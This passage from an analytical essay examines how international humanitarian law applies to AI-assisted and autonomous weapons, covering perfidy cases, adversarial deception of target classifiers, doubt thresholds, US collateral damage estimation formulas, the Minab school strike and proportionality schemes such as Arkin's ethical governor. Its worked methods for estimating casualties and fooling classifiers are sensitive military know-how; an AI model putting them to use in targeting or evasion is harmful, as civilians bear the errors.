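The bombers were plainly lawful targets. The Lieber Institute finds that states largely accept that armies may put civilian objects to military use, although the objects then become targets. It leaves open whether some uses amount to perfidy. A perfidy charge over Spiderweb would face two obstacles. The ban concerns killing, injuring or capturing people, and the Ukrainians were aiming at parked aircraft. The drones also flew to the bases undisguised, so the link between the false cargo and any casualties is indirect,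 and the Lieber Institute's *I Spy* treats remoteness and proximate cause as factors in establishing perfidy. Even if the operation was lawful, it gave Russian guards a reason to suspect every lorry near an air base. Weaver (2025) predicted "a new era of paranoia" and disruption to Russia's internal economy.

Arms makers also sell missile launchers built into standard shipping containers. Russia's Club-K, on the market since about 2010, fits four cruise missiles into a forty-foot container. An enemy merchant ship carrying one may become a lawful target under the San Remo Manual's criteria. If its crew fire while posing as civilian sailors, the attack is perfidious under the manual's wording. It is less clear that Article 37 applies if the victims were hundreds of miles away and never relied on the ship's appearance. A camera outside the ship would be unlikely to pick out the one armed container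 among thousands.

The third case is a US military attack on 2 September 2025 that killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean. The Trump administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. Officials told Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (*US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*) that the attacking plane had civilian-looking paint and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. It flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it, while its transponder broadcast a military code. Steven Lepper, a retired senior Air Force lawyer, told the reporters that the attack was a war crime if the paint tricked those people into not fleeing or surrendering.

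*Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on a Duke University law blog, replies that perfidy requires a specific intent to betray trust in a protected status. It argues that an aircrew with that intent would be unlikely to broadcast a military code, and that the boat had turned round before the strike, apparently because the people aboard had recognised a military aircraft. According to Anews' *US used civilian-looking aircraft in deadly drug boat strike, officials say* (2026), an official also said that the plane already looked civilian and had not been altered for this mission.

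These points weaken the charge of perfidy. They answer the San Remo Manual's rule on aircraft less fully, because that rule does not mention an intent to betray, though the manual is not binding. The dispute also assumes an armed conflict, but many specialists deny that the United States is in one with drug cartels and regard the killings as murder. The strikes have continued, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026).

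### When the enemy knows the target profile

Developers can at least try to measure how often haze and unusual hulls cause errors, but an enemy who knows the target profile can seek out the conditions under which the software fails. If a weapon spares ships that broadcast a merchant identity and keep to 14 knots, enemy warships can do both. The enemy might learn the profile from a captured weapon, as Ukrainian experts did when they read code from the unencrypted minicomputer in Zaporizhzhia, or by watching which ships the weapon spares.

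False identity broadcasts are easy to make and already common among smugglers. The tanker Kingsway evaded the authorities for more than four years while trading oil with North Korea, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar*. Its operators repeatedly changed its name, flag, paint and identification number, and broadcast false positions. *Evolution of deceptive shipping practices*, by the marine insurers' association IUMI, attributes most of the recent change in such deception to crews disabling or manipulating AIS. Defenders who catch a false broadcast therefore can't conclude that the ship is a disguised warship, because it may equally be a civilian tanker dodging sanctions.

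Decoys can cause the opposite error. A float that looks like a destroyer on radar may draw a missile towards a nearby ferry. A warship could also broadcast the identities of fishing boats that do not exist, so that the defenders' software counts imaginary civilians near the warship and holds fire.

Image classifiers can also be misled because they learn whichever visual patterns went with each label in their training pictures, and these may not be the features a person would use. Researchers can search for a pattern that changes the label and print it on a panel. With that panel on a destroyer, a person would still see a destroyer with odd markings. Developers can train the software on altered images, but this works best against the alterations they thought of. The methods used in recent wars are cruder. Nobody has shown that the plastic sheets around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks work. The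 Spiderweb lorries did get through, but it is unknown whether any software examined pictures of them.

Disguises fool people too, as they fooled the submarine crews. But every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, so a disguise that fools one weapon will probably fool every other weapon running that program until the developers change the software.

In the invented 50-ship strait, a ship has a 4% chance of being hostile (odds of 1 to 24) before the classifier assesses it. The classifier is 49.5 times more likely to flag a hostile ship than a freighter (0.99 ÷ 0.02), so a flag raises the odds to about 2.06 to 1, or a 67% chance.

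Suppose the enemy now copies freighters so well that the classifier flags only 4% of hostile ships. The ratio falls to 2 (0.04 ÷ 0.02), and the odds that a flagged ship is hostile fall to 1 to 12, a chance of about 8%. The weapon misses nearly all the enemy's ships, and twelve of every thirteen ships it flags are civilian.

The AI's operators might respond by setting it to flag more ships. If it then flagged half of the disguised ships and a quarter of the freighters, it would still be only twice as likely to flag a disguised ship as a freighter. On average, it would flag one disguised ship and twelve freighters, which would have 264 people aboard if each had a crew of 22.

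The defenders need cues that are hard to fake. A warship can easily use a false name, but it would struggle to acquire a year-long record of loading grain in ports where inspectors saw the cargo, or to aim some of its weapons without switching on a radar that reveals it as a warship.

### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, much as Article 52 does for houses and schools. The San Remo Manual has a similar presumption for vessels exempt from attack, which include small coastal fishing boats. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that states have never treated just any doubt as enough to trigger the rule, and that hardly any attack would be lawful if they did. The negotiators of the 1970s did not specify how much doubt is necessary.

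Governments have since chosen different standards. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, while a 2013 American policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka* (Schmitt, 2024) finds no fixed threshold, but reports that the Pentagon's manual now directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A 67% chance that a ship is hostile would satisfy a test of "more likely than not" but fail one of near certainty, so somebody has to choose the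 standard before software can apply it.

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the required certainty should vary with the stakes. In their formula, an attacker may treat the target as a military objective if

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

The left side is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the chance of achieving it. That chance depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon will destroy it, and how far destroying it would achieve the wider effect. The right side is the harm done if the target is really civilian, multiplied by the chance of that harm.

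Suppose the defenders' gun would certainly destroy the fishing boat, and destroying a hostile boat would fully achieve their aim. Under the formula, the attack then passes if the odds that the boat is hostile exceed the ratio of harm to military value. If the boat is 67% likely to be hostile, saving the warship must be worth more than about half as much as the harm of killing innocent fishermen. If the likelihood is 8%, saving the warship must be worth more than twelve times as much as that harm.

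Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can put exact numbers on these values. A classifier could at best help estimate the probability, and its score is unreliable even for that when the enemy is imitating civilians.

If the stakes are high enough, the formula also seems to permit an attack on a boat that is probably full of fishermen, which leaves little of the presumption that they are civilians. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, avoids this by requiring that the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, however high the stakes. Above that minimum, Haque demands more certainty as the target's military value falls, because he thinks it worse to kill an innocent person by mistake than to spare a dangerous one. His rule would forbid an attack on the boat if there were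 only an 8% chance that it was a lawful target.

Schmitt and Schauss's approach is closer to what states do, while Haque's fits the wording of Article 50 better. His minimum is also the safer rule to build into a machine, because an exaggerated estimate of the threat could not then by itself lead the machine to fire on probable civilians. (Killing on a small chance of stopping a large attack is also a moral problem, which the choice of whom to save raises again.)

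### What a system should do in doubt

If a force holds fire whenever it is unsure that a target is hostile, an enemy can get close just by creating doubt. In October 2000 two men brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the American destroyer Cole in the port of Aden and killed 17 sailors. Waiting is less dangerous if only an unmanned vessel is at risk. Its owners can let it wait for proof of an attack, and the British exception for protecting troops would hardly apply.

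Warning the boat helps the defenders identify it only if fishermen and attackers would react differently. A prepared attacker can answer a radio call with a plausible story, while a real fisherman may have no radio or not understand the language. An order to stop or turn away is more informative, because an attacker who obeys has to give up or delay the attack. But the boat in the strait is drifting, and a fisherman with a dead engine cannot obey, while an attacker can fake engine failure. If the defenders publish a safe route and speed for civilian boats, they make innocent crews easier to recognise but also tell the enemy what to imitate.

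Inspecting a ship up close can provide better evidence, at some risk to the inspectors. In November 1941, the Australian cruiser Sydney approached what appeared to be a Dutch merchant ship off Western Australia to identify it. The ship was the German raider Kormoran, which raised the German flag and opened fire. All 645 people aboard the Sydney died. Today an unmanned boat with a camera could approach first, but the enemy could still send out more suspicious boats than the defenders have cameras to inspect.

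Handing the decision to a human operator adds little if the operator sees only the same unclear data as the software. The operator can contribute more by asking the coastguard about missing fishermen or ordering another sensor to look. An enemy can overload the operator with doubtful contacts or jam the link, so the designers must also decide what the weapon does when nobody answers. Firing by default could kill real fishermen, but holding fire would let attackers protect themselves by jamming the link.

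The defenders can use these measures one after another if they start early enough. A boat drifting at two knots takes half an hour to cover a nautical mile, which may be enough time to call it, send a camera and move the large ship out of its path. An enemy who understood this would start the boat's engine just as the destroyer fired its missiles, when the defenders would have only ninety seconds to do everything.

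## Estimating how many civilians an attack would harm

Even when the defenders are certain that the destroyer is hostile, they must still predict what an explosion aboard it would do to the 22 people on the freighter. Armed forces call this collateral damage estimation. The American procedure is the easiest to examine because one edition of its rulebook, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), has become public. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, commands now use a classified successor, so some details may have changed.

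### How American analysts make an estimate

Analysts first check that someone has positively identified the target, and they stop if nobody has. According to a footnote in the rulebook, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, an error that occurs before analysts estimate any harm. Analysts also ask whether the target serves civilians or has civilian staff. If so, they count everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise.

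They then mark out a zone around the target, set by the "collateral effects radius", and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. The first radius is large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American arsenal, and if the zone contains nothing civilian, commanders may use nearly all of them. Otherwise, analysts repeat the check with the radius for precision-guided weapons, then for a particular warhead, and finally for one that explodes underground or inside the target, where earth or walls absorb the fragments.

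Each radius combines the reach of the blast or fragments with the distance by which the weapon may miss. The possible miss has two sources, the weapon's own inaccuracy and mistakes in the target's coordinates:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Suppose 90% of bombs land within 5 metres of their aimpoint, and 90% of target coordinates are accurate to within 12 metres (both distances are invented). The total error, measured the same way, is √(25 + 144) = 13 metres. A perfectly accurate bomb would reduce it only to 12 metres, so the attacker would gain more from better coordinates.

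People outside the radius still face some risk. Most of the radii are set so that someone standing beyond them, unprotected and in the open, has a less than 10% chance of being seriously wounded.

Analysts can also change the direction a weapon comes from and where it explodes. Most of the lethal fragments fly forward along its path, so a bomb that comes in parallel to a row of houses endangers them less than one flying towards them. A bomb that explodes in the air damages buildings less but sprays more fragments at people outdoors. Each restriction may also make the attack less likely to succeed, or more dangerous for the aircrew.

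If civilians remain inside the radius whatever the analysts try, they calculate the expected casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

Regional tables list the number of people for each type of building, with separate values for day, night and special events. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. Casualties include the injured as well as the dead.

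### A worked example

In this invented case, planners want to bomb an enemy missile command post in a coastal town. They have chosen the smallest suitable bomb and a delayed fuze, but a one-storey workshop of 8,000 square feet still lies entirely within the inner half of the radius. Next to the workshop is a block of flats with 20,000 square feet of floor space, half of which is in the outer part.

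| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Day estimate | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 8,000 | 3 / 0 | 1.0 | 24 | 0 |
| Flats | 10,000 | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 27 | 10 |

The planners should attack at night, even though the flats are fuller then. Under the 2015 rules, if the casualty threshold had been 15, the commander could have approved a night attack but not a day attack. If both estimates had exceeded the threshold, the decision would have gone to the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it. The Pentagon dropped this threshold from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

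Small changes in the inputs can overturn the result, even with the same bomb and the same target. If the workshop has started a night shift as large as its day shift, the night estimate rises from 10 to 34. If one corner of the flats lies just inside the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor for the flats rises to 1.0 and they alone account for 40 casualties at night. If the workshop closed two years ago and reopened as a school with 20 people per 1,000 square feet, the day estimate is 163.

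### Which parts a machine can do

The radii are based mostly on physics. Engineers derive them from weapons tests, observations in combat and computer models, and round them up to be cautious. The engineers assume that the weapon works as designed, and they leave out secondary explosions, such as those from a burning fuel tank or ammunition store, because nobody can predict these consistently.

Software is well suited to the geometry and arithmetic of these estimates. It can measure distances on a map, add up floor areas and compare hundreds of combinations of bomb, fuze and direction in the time a person takes to assess one. It can also help to recognise buildings and vehicles in pictures, but less reliably. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, an American military system that combines intelligence from many sources, identified objects correctly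 about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe current software, but they show how much performance can depend on visibility.

Analysts can't work out the number of people in the workshop from physics or faster arithmetic. They may have watched the building for a week, or they may have only a regional average for workshops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count". Their method also leaves out people walking or driving past, unless intelligence makes their presence predictable. A narrow system that automated the worksheet would have all the same gaps, and it would produce an estimate equally quickly if the number of occupants were a guess.

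### Deaths after the explosion

Some attacks kill more people through their later effects than through the blast. In another invented case, a missile hits a power station that supplies both a radar base and a city, and kills three workers. The hospital's generators have fuel for two days, and the water pumps have no backup power. If engineers restore power quickly, nobody else dies. Planners think there is a 40% chance that repairs will take ten days, and that 50 people would then die in hospital or from drinking dirty water. The expected number of later deaths is 0.4 × 50 = 20, nearly seven times the number the missile kills directly.

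Protocol I covers the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause and does not limit this to the first few minutes. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, concludes that attackers must count the harm they could reasonably foresee the attack causing. Gillard counts disease as injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is hard to measure.

Lawyers increasingly agree that foreseeable indirect effects count, according to *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017), but it remains unclear how far along the chain of consequences an attacker must look. The British military manual gives the example of burning fuel that flows from a bombed depot into a residential area. An expert manual on air and missile warfare excludes effects that are too remote or that nobody could reasonably foresee. If a missile cuts off power and patients die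 within days, their deaths seem to count. It would be much harder to attribute a death two winters later to the same missile, after the city had failed to replace a transformer.

The American worksheet covers casualties from toxic plumes, floods and other environmental hazards, but not deaths caused by a loss of electricity. Commanders may consider such deaths separately. A machine that relied on the worksheet alone would count the three workers and miss the other 20 people.

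Software could help estimate how many civilians an attack on a power grid would harm, since engineers already use models to predict how failures spread through a grid. Those models would still need to include hospitals' fuel supplies and how long repairs take during a war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. KEYT, an American television station, reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, other public material and interviews, and concluded that at least one of the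 missiles was American. By early July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

The school's site was once part of a military compound, but satellite images show that it had changed long before the attack. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

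According to unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation into the mistake, an American analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site again in later years but did not correct that database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials also blamed the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and cuts in the staff who worked on protecting civilians. As of October, the Pentagon had not released its report, and officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

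AI's role is less certain. Senior American officials have said that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Earlier reports cited by The Decoder, a technology news site, said that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the reporting does not establish that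 an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in the Minab attack shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a separate strike on Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

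If planners applied the published method to a record that described the school as a military building, they would not have counted the children inside. More accurate missiles or a better blast model would not have saved them. The 2015 rulebook requires analysts to warn the commander of the additional risk if they cannot use imagery less than 90 days old, but recent imagery helps only if someone compares it with the record.

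Narrow software might do that comparison well. A program trained to find playgrounds and school walls could check every entry in a target database overnight and send the mismatches to an analyst. After the attack came to light, Palantir developed tools to recheck the underlying intelligence.

### Comparing estimates with what happened

An estimate made before an attack can be wrong even if the analysts followed every step. To test the method, investigators would need to compare the estimates for many strikes with reliable counts of the people harmed. The Pentagon says it regularly updates the method with analysis of its weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. The newspaper also quotes a call to check for errors in both directions, since overestimates prevent lawful attacks and underestimates lead to civilian deaths.

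Civilian deaths are difficult to count. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq by the American-led coalition against Islamic State. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, whereas the coalition's own figures for Iraq implied about one in 157. The three areas they surveyed may not represent the whole country, and their results test the coalition's count of deaths after its strikes, not its estimates beforehand. But checking those estimates against the official count would probably have made them look far more accurate than they were.

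Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts expect two civilian casualties from each of 100 strikes, or 200 in all. The strikes cause 500, but the armed force records only 100. Its analysts conclude that their method overestimates harm by a factor of two, so they halve future estimates. Their estimates then fall from 40% of the true harm to 20%. Machine-learning software trained on those records would learn the same error, and would score well if its developers tested it on more records with the same undercount.

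Two signs of this problem are a suspiciously large number of strikes with no recorded harm and a persistent gap between the military's count and those of hospitals, cemeteries or independent investigators.

Other errors leave different evidence. Stale maps are the easiest to find before anyone fires. An auditor could pick 500 entries at random from a target database and compare them with recent pictures. If 25 of the sites had changed from military to civilian use, a campaign against 1,000 similar targets could be expected to hit about 50 civilian sites by mistake. (These numbers are also invented.)

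Hidden occupants are harder to detect because the map may be correct. Families often move into cellars when bombing begins, so tables based on normal habits put too many people in the upper flats and too few underground. Video of a collapsed building may show no bodies. The mistake becomes clear when rescuers dig or relatives report who is missing, and it may appear in the records as repeated underestimates for buildings with large basements.

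People may also arrive at the target after the weapon is launched. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, long enough for an empty school to fill up. Timestamped pictures from just before impact would show this if a drone or the missile was recording. If most of the dead were in the street or in vehicles, that would suggest they were passers-by whom the estimate had left out.

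### A target that moves

The destroyer in the strait makes every part of the estimate harder. For a moving target, American analysts need to know how far away the nearest civilian object will be when the weapon explodes. They have to allow for the delay before launch, the weapon's flight time, and the target's speed and possible turns.

In an invented example, the freighter is 400 metres behind the destroyer, the weapon's radius is 300 metres and the missile takes 60 seconds to arrive. At 12 knots, the freighter covers about 370 metres in that time. If the destroyer moves ahead at the same speed, the freighter stays 400 metres away, outside the radius. If the destroyer has stopped to fire, the freighter will be only about 30 metres away at impact. A narrow system could calculate many such paths and keep updating them during the flight. It would need a sensor that can track both ships and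 a missile that can turn away if the gap closes.

The American weapon tables may be inaccurate at sea. They assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that effects can reach significantly farther over flat, open terrain. They also leave out secondary explosions, which matter more when the target is a destroyer full of fuel and missiles. A system for use at sea would need data from tests against ships, including an estimate of how often a hit sets off the ammunition on board.

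The system would then need to know how many people are on the freighter and where they are. A crew list from the owner or the last port would give a far better count than an average number of people per square foot. On many freighters the crew live near the stern, so if the ship is following the destroyer, most of its length lies between them and the blast. They lose that protection if the ship turns or they are working on the bow. If the freighter sinks, their survival also depends on the water temperature and whether anyone can rescue them during a battle.

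The rulebook allows a quicker field estimate when time is short, usually made by aircrew or observers near the front, but describes it as a degraded form of the method. In ninety seconds, the defenders' software might estimate a 30% chance that the freighter is inside the radius and, if it is, a 25% chance that each person aboard is hurt. With a crew of 22, the expected number of casualties is 22 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 1.65. This is an average over a 70% chance that the freighter is outside the radius and a 30% chance that it is inside, where the explosion would hurt five or six people on average. If the ship had picked up 200 refugees the day before, the expected number would be 16.65.

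The missile's sensors are unlikely to detect the refugees below deck. The defenders might learn about them by asking a coastguard officer or a shipping agent. If the system has no reliable figure for the number of people aboard, it should report the number as unknown and show how the estimated harm changes across a plausible range. Treating a missing figure as zero would make the attack look harmless.

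## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The defenders' software estimates that firing on the destroyer would cause about 1.65 expected casualties on the freighter. The defenders must decide whether that is excessive compared with the advantage of hitting the destroyer. A program can easily check whether 1.65 is above or below a limit, but the law does not specify one, so someone else has to set it.

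### Why the comparison is hard

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, except when the advantage is saving lives. The philosopher Zając (2023) discusses an American captain who came under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive people out of a building, the captain fired missiles at it, killing a mother and child he knew were inside. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, he killed two civilians to save two soldiers. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a state may accept roughly that ratio, which would allow this attack but not one on the same building with six civilians inside. Most attacks can't be compared so directly. Capturing a hill or destroying a radar may eventually save lives, but nobody can say how many.

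Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a military advantage. Gisel describes two views in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the record of a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts. The narrow view includes only captured ground and losses to the enemy's forces, while the wider view adds anything else that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. Most lawyers exclude purely political gains, but even that limit is uncertain. Winter points out in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* that an international commission found an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station proportionate partly because it put pressure on Eritrea to accept a ceasefire.

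The advantage of destroying an object also depends on the attacker's plans and can change within an hour. A tank beside a minor road may matter little until a general chooses that road for an offensive. If the destroyer in the strait has fired its last missile, sinking it will not protect the city tonight, though it would keep the ship out of later battles. If it has six more missiles ready and the defenders have used their four interceptors, thousands of lives may depend on hitting it. The chance of success matters too. Prosecutors at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia argued that a target's value must be considered together with the likelihood of destroying it. A shot with a 30% chance of disabling the destroyer offers less advantage than one with a 90% chance, even if both would hurt the same number of people on the freighter.

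"Excessive" has no agreed number either, although some cases are clear. The same tribunal considered the shelling of a football match in Sarajevo, where a crowd of about 200 included many children. The judges found that an attack on that crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive harm, even though a significant number of soldiers were there. At the 2016 meeting, one expert described an attack that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and damage a school. The expert thought there was no straight answer to whether that harm would be excessive. Others had seen armed forces give radically different answers to the same hypothetical case.

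Lawyers disagree even about how to treat close cases. Because the law forbids only excessive harm, many think a commander may attack when the balance is unclear. Adil Haque, who also wants a minimum level of evidence before anyone attacks a doubtful target, would allow only attacks that are clearly proportionate. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Protocol I also favours civilians where there is reason to hesitate. Programmers have to settle this question, even though a commander may never do so, because the software has to do something when a case is close.

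### One strike or the whole attack

In 1944, before the Normandy landings, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais so that the Germans would expect the invasion there. The raids helped the landings succeed as part of this deception, though a lawyer who considered one raid alone might see little military advantage in it.

Many states, including Britain, Germany and Canada, declared when they ratified Protocol I that they would measure advantage by the attack "as a whole", but they did not say how large the whole could be. Some lawyers would include the entire military campaign. Others accept only an operation with defined limits, because almost any number of deaths can look small beside winning a war. In the Sarajevo case, the prosecutors asked the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so for at least the shelling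 of the football match.

The ICRC holds that attackers must assess civilian harm on the same scale as military advantage. Winter, a British law lecturer, agrees, and criticises states for counting their own gains more broadly than civilian losses. The law is less clear when many lawful strikes together cause great harm. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal once suggested that a series of borderline attacks might be unlawful in combination. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them.

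It makes a large difference whether software assesses each strike separately or the operation as a whole. Suppose commanders decide that an operation of ten strikes justifies up to 20 civilian casualties in total (an invented figure). If the software credits every strike with the advantage of the whole operation, it could allow 20 casualties per strike, or 200 in total. Limiting each strike to two casualties would prevent this, but it would also block an attack on the enemy's headquarters that was likely to cause five, even if the other nine strikes caused none.

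A shared allowance would avoid both errors. Each weapon would subtract its expected harm from the remaining total before firing, so the weapons would have to stay in contact. In *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Dutch military lawyer van den Boogaard notes that an enemy could jam or hack such a network, and that this danger is one reason armed forces want autonomous weapons.

Subtraction would also leave out harm that arises only when strikes combine. Van den Boogaard imagines a swarm of armed drones attacking vehicles in a city. Each attack is proportionate, but together they start fires that cut off every escape route. He concludes that someone must assess the swarm's attacks collectively as well as one by one, and that software should not make decisions at that level without a human commander.

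### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the "ethical governor", one of the best-known schemes for making a machine obey the law of war. It is a program that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

1. The robot's sensors report what the target appears to be and how certain they are. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire, but it may move to get a better view.
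2. The program turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules for that mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot and informs the operator.
3. The program checks whether the mission's rules positively require lethal force against this target. If they don't, it blocks the shot.
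4. It selects the most effective weapon and considers every position from which that weapon would neutralise the target without breaking a prohibition. It calculates the "carnage" from each position and keeps the lowest figure.
5. If that figure is too high given the military necessity of the target, the program switches to a less effective weapon and repeats step 4. If the figure is acceptable, the robot fires. If no weapons are left to try, it does not.

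The published procedure can select a heavy missile even when a light one would disable the target with fewer casualties. Suppose the heavy missile would cause six casualties from the best position, the light missile would cause two, and the acceptable maximum is seven. The program checks the heavy missile first and fires it because six is within the limit. It never checks the light missile, although the duty to take precautions may require the defenders to use it. Programmers could fix this by having the software compare all the adequate weapons before choosing one.

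Step 5 is harder to fix. To decide whether the carnage is "too high given the military necessity", the program needs as input how much harm each degree of necessity would justify, which is the proportionality judgement itself. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concludes that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response is proportional.

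The governor is better suited to fixed prohibitions. If a rule forbids firing within 200 metres of a hospital, and the map and sensors are accurate, the program will reliably apply it and can show the operator which rule blocked the shot. A commander could use many such rules to keep a weapon away from places where weighing harm against advantage would be hardest.

Some armed forces already use tables that rank harm and advantage as low, medium or high. These tables immediately classify an attack with low advantage and high harm as excessive, while other combinations may go to a more senior commander. Zając objects that the tables only move the vagueness, because officers must now define "moderate" instead of "excessive". This is true of the middle of the table, but almost any definition of the categories gives the same answer in the corners, so a table could still stop a machine from making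 some terrible mistakes.

### Deciding before the machine is launched

Zając agrees that software without a human-level understanding of the world cannot decide what harm is excessive. He asks whether people could decide on its behalf before they launch it. He describes a proportionality assessment as estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage and judging whether the harm is excessive. Different people can do these tasks at different times. Software could estimate the harm just before the strike, while commanders could do the rest hours or sometimes days earlier. He proposes three ways to arrange this.

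The simplest approach is to send autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or where precautions will prevent any harm to them. Zając thinks this would permit most naval combat, nearly all air combat, and some fighting in deserts, jungles and polar regions. Unmanned machines may also be able to take precautions that commanders would not ask of soldiers, such as letting the enemy shoot first. Naval battles are usually far from civilians, but the one in the strait has a freighter in the middle of it, which shows the limit of this approach.

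Commanders could also make the judgement for a particular target. A general might decide that destroying a certain railway bridge tomorrow would justify up to four civilian casualties. On arrival, the weapon would estimate the civilian casualties and turn back if the estimate exceeded four. Zając sees no moral difference between this weapon and a human pilot who follows a commander's conditions without knowing the whole plan. He thinks the weapon might even have an advantage, because a pilot who badly wants to complete a mission may underestimate the casualties.

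How long a proportionality judgement stays valid depends on the target. A railway link that matters to the enemy's supplies today will probably matter tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may become irrelevant within an hour. Zając therefore proposes that autonomous weapons strike within about the same time after the commander's decision as a human pilot would, usually hours or perhaps a day.

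His most ambitious proposal covers targets that nobody has picked individually. Commanders would give each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", the greatest civilian harm they would accept for destroying one piece of it. The figure would apply only in a particular sector, and commanders would revise it every few days. The weapon would then search for equipment of that type.

### A price tag at work

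Suppose the enemy also has forces on the far shore of the strait, and the defenders send an armed drone to attack them. The commander has set limits for the next two days. The drone finds a vehicle near a farm and estimates that a strike would cause five civilian casualties.

| Type of target | Maximum casualties | Decision at five expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1 | Hold fire |
| Radar | 4 | Hold fire |
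| Missile launcher | 8 | Fire |

The vehicle is a missile launcher, so the drone fires. When the commander set the limit at eight, launchers of this type were bombarding the port every night, so that limit may have been defensible.

The next morning, another drone finds an identical launcher beside an identical farm. Overnight, the defenders destroyed the enemy's missile depot and the ships that could have resupplied it, so the launcher is empty and will probably stay empty for weeks. Destroying it would still deprive the enemy of an expensive vehicle, but few commanders would accept five civilian casualties for that. The drone fires anyway, because it correctly estimates five casualties and that is still below its limit of eight.

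The same table can also produce the opposite error. A radar on the shore may be guiding missiles that will reach the city in ten minutes. If a strike on the radar would cause five casualties, the drone cannot attack it because the limit for radars is four.

Zając expects errors of that second kind and accepts them. He argues that a price tag should reflect only the minimum value that a type of equipment has in almost any circumstances, so the machine will usually underestimate the advantage of destroying it and be more cautious than a person. He recognises exceptions, such as an enemy about to surrender or a vehicle that its crew has abandoned. The empty launcher suggests that there are more exceptions than these. The limit for launchers would be a true minimum only if it were low enough for an empty one, perhaps a single casualty. But then the drone would also have spared the loaded launcher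 that was bombarding the port.

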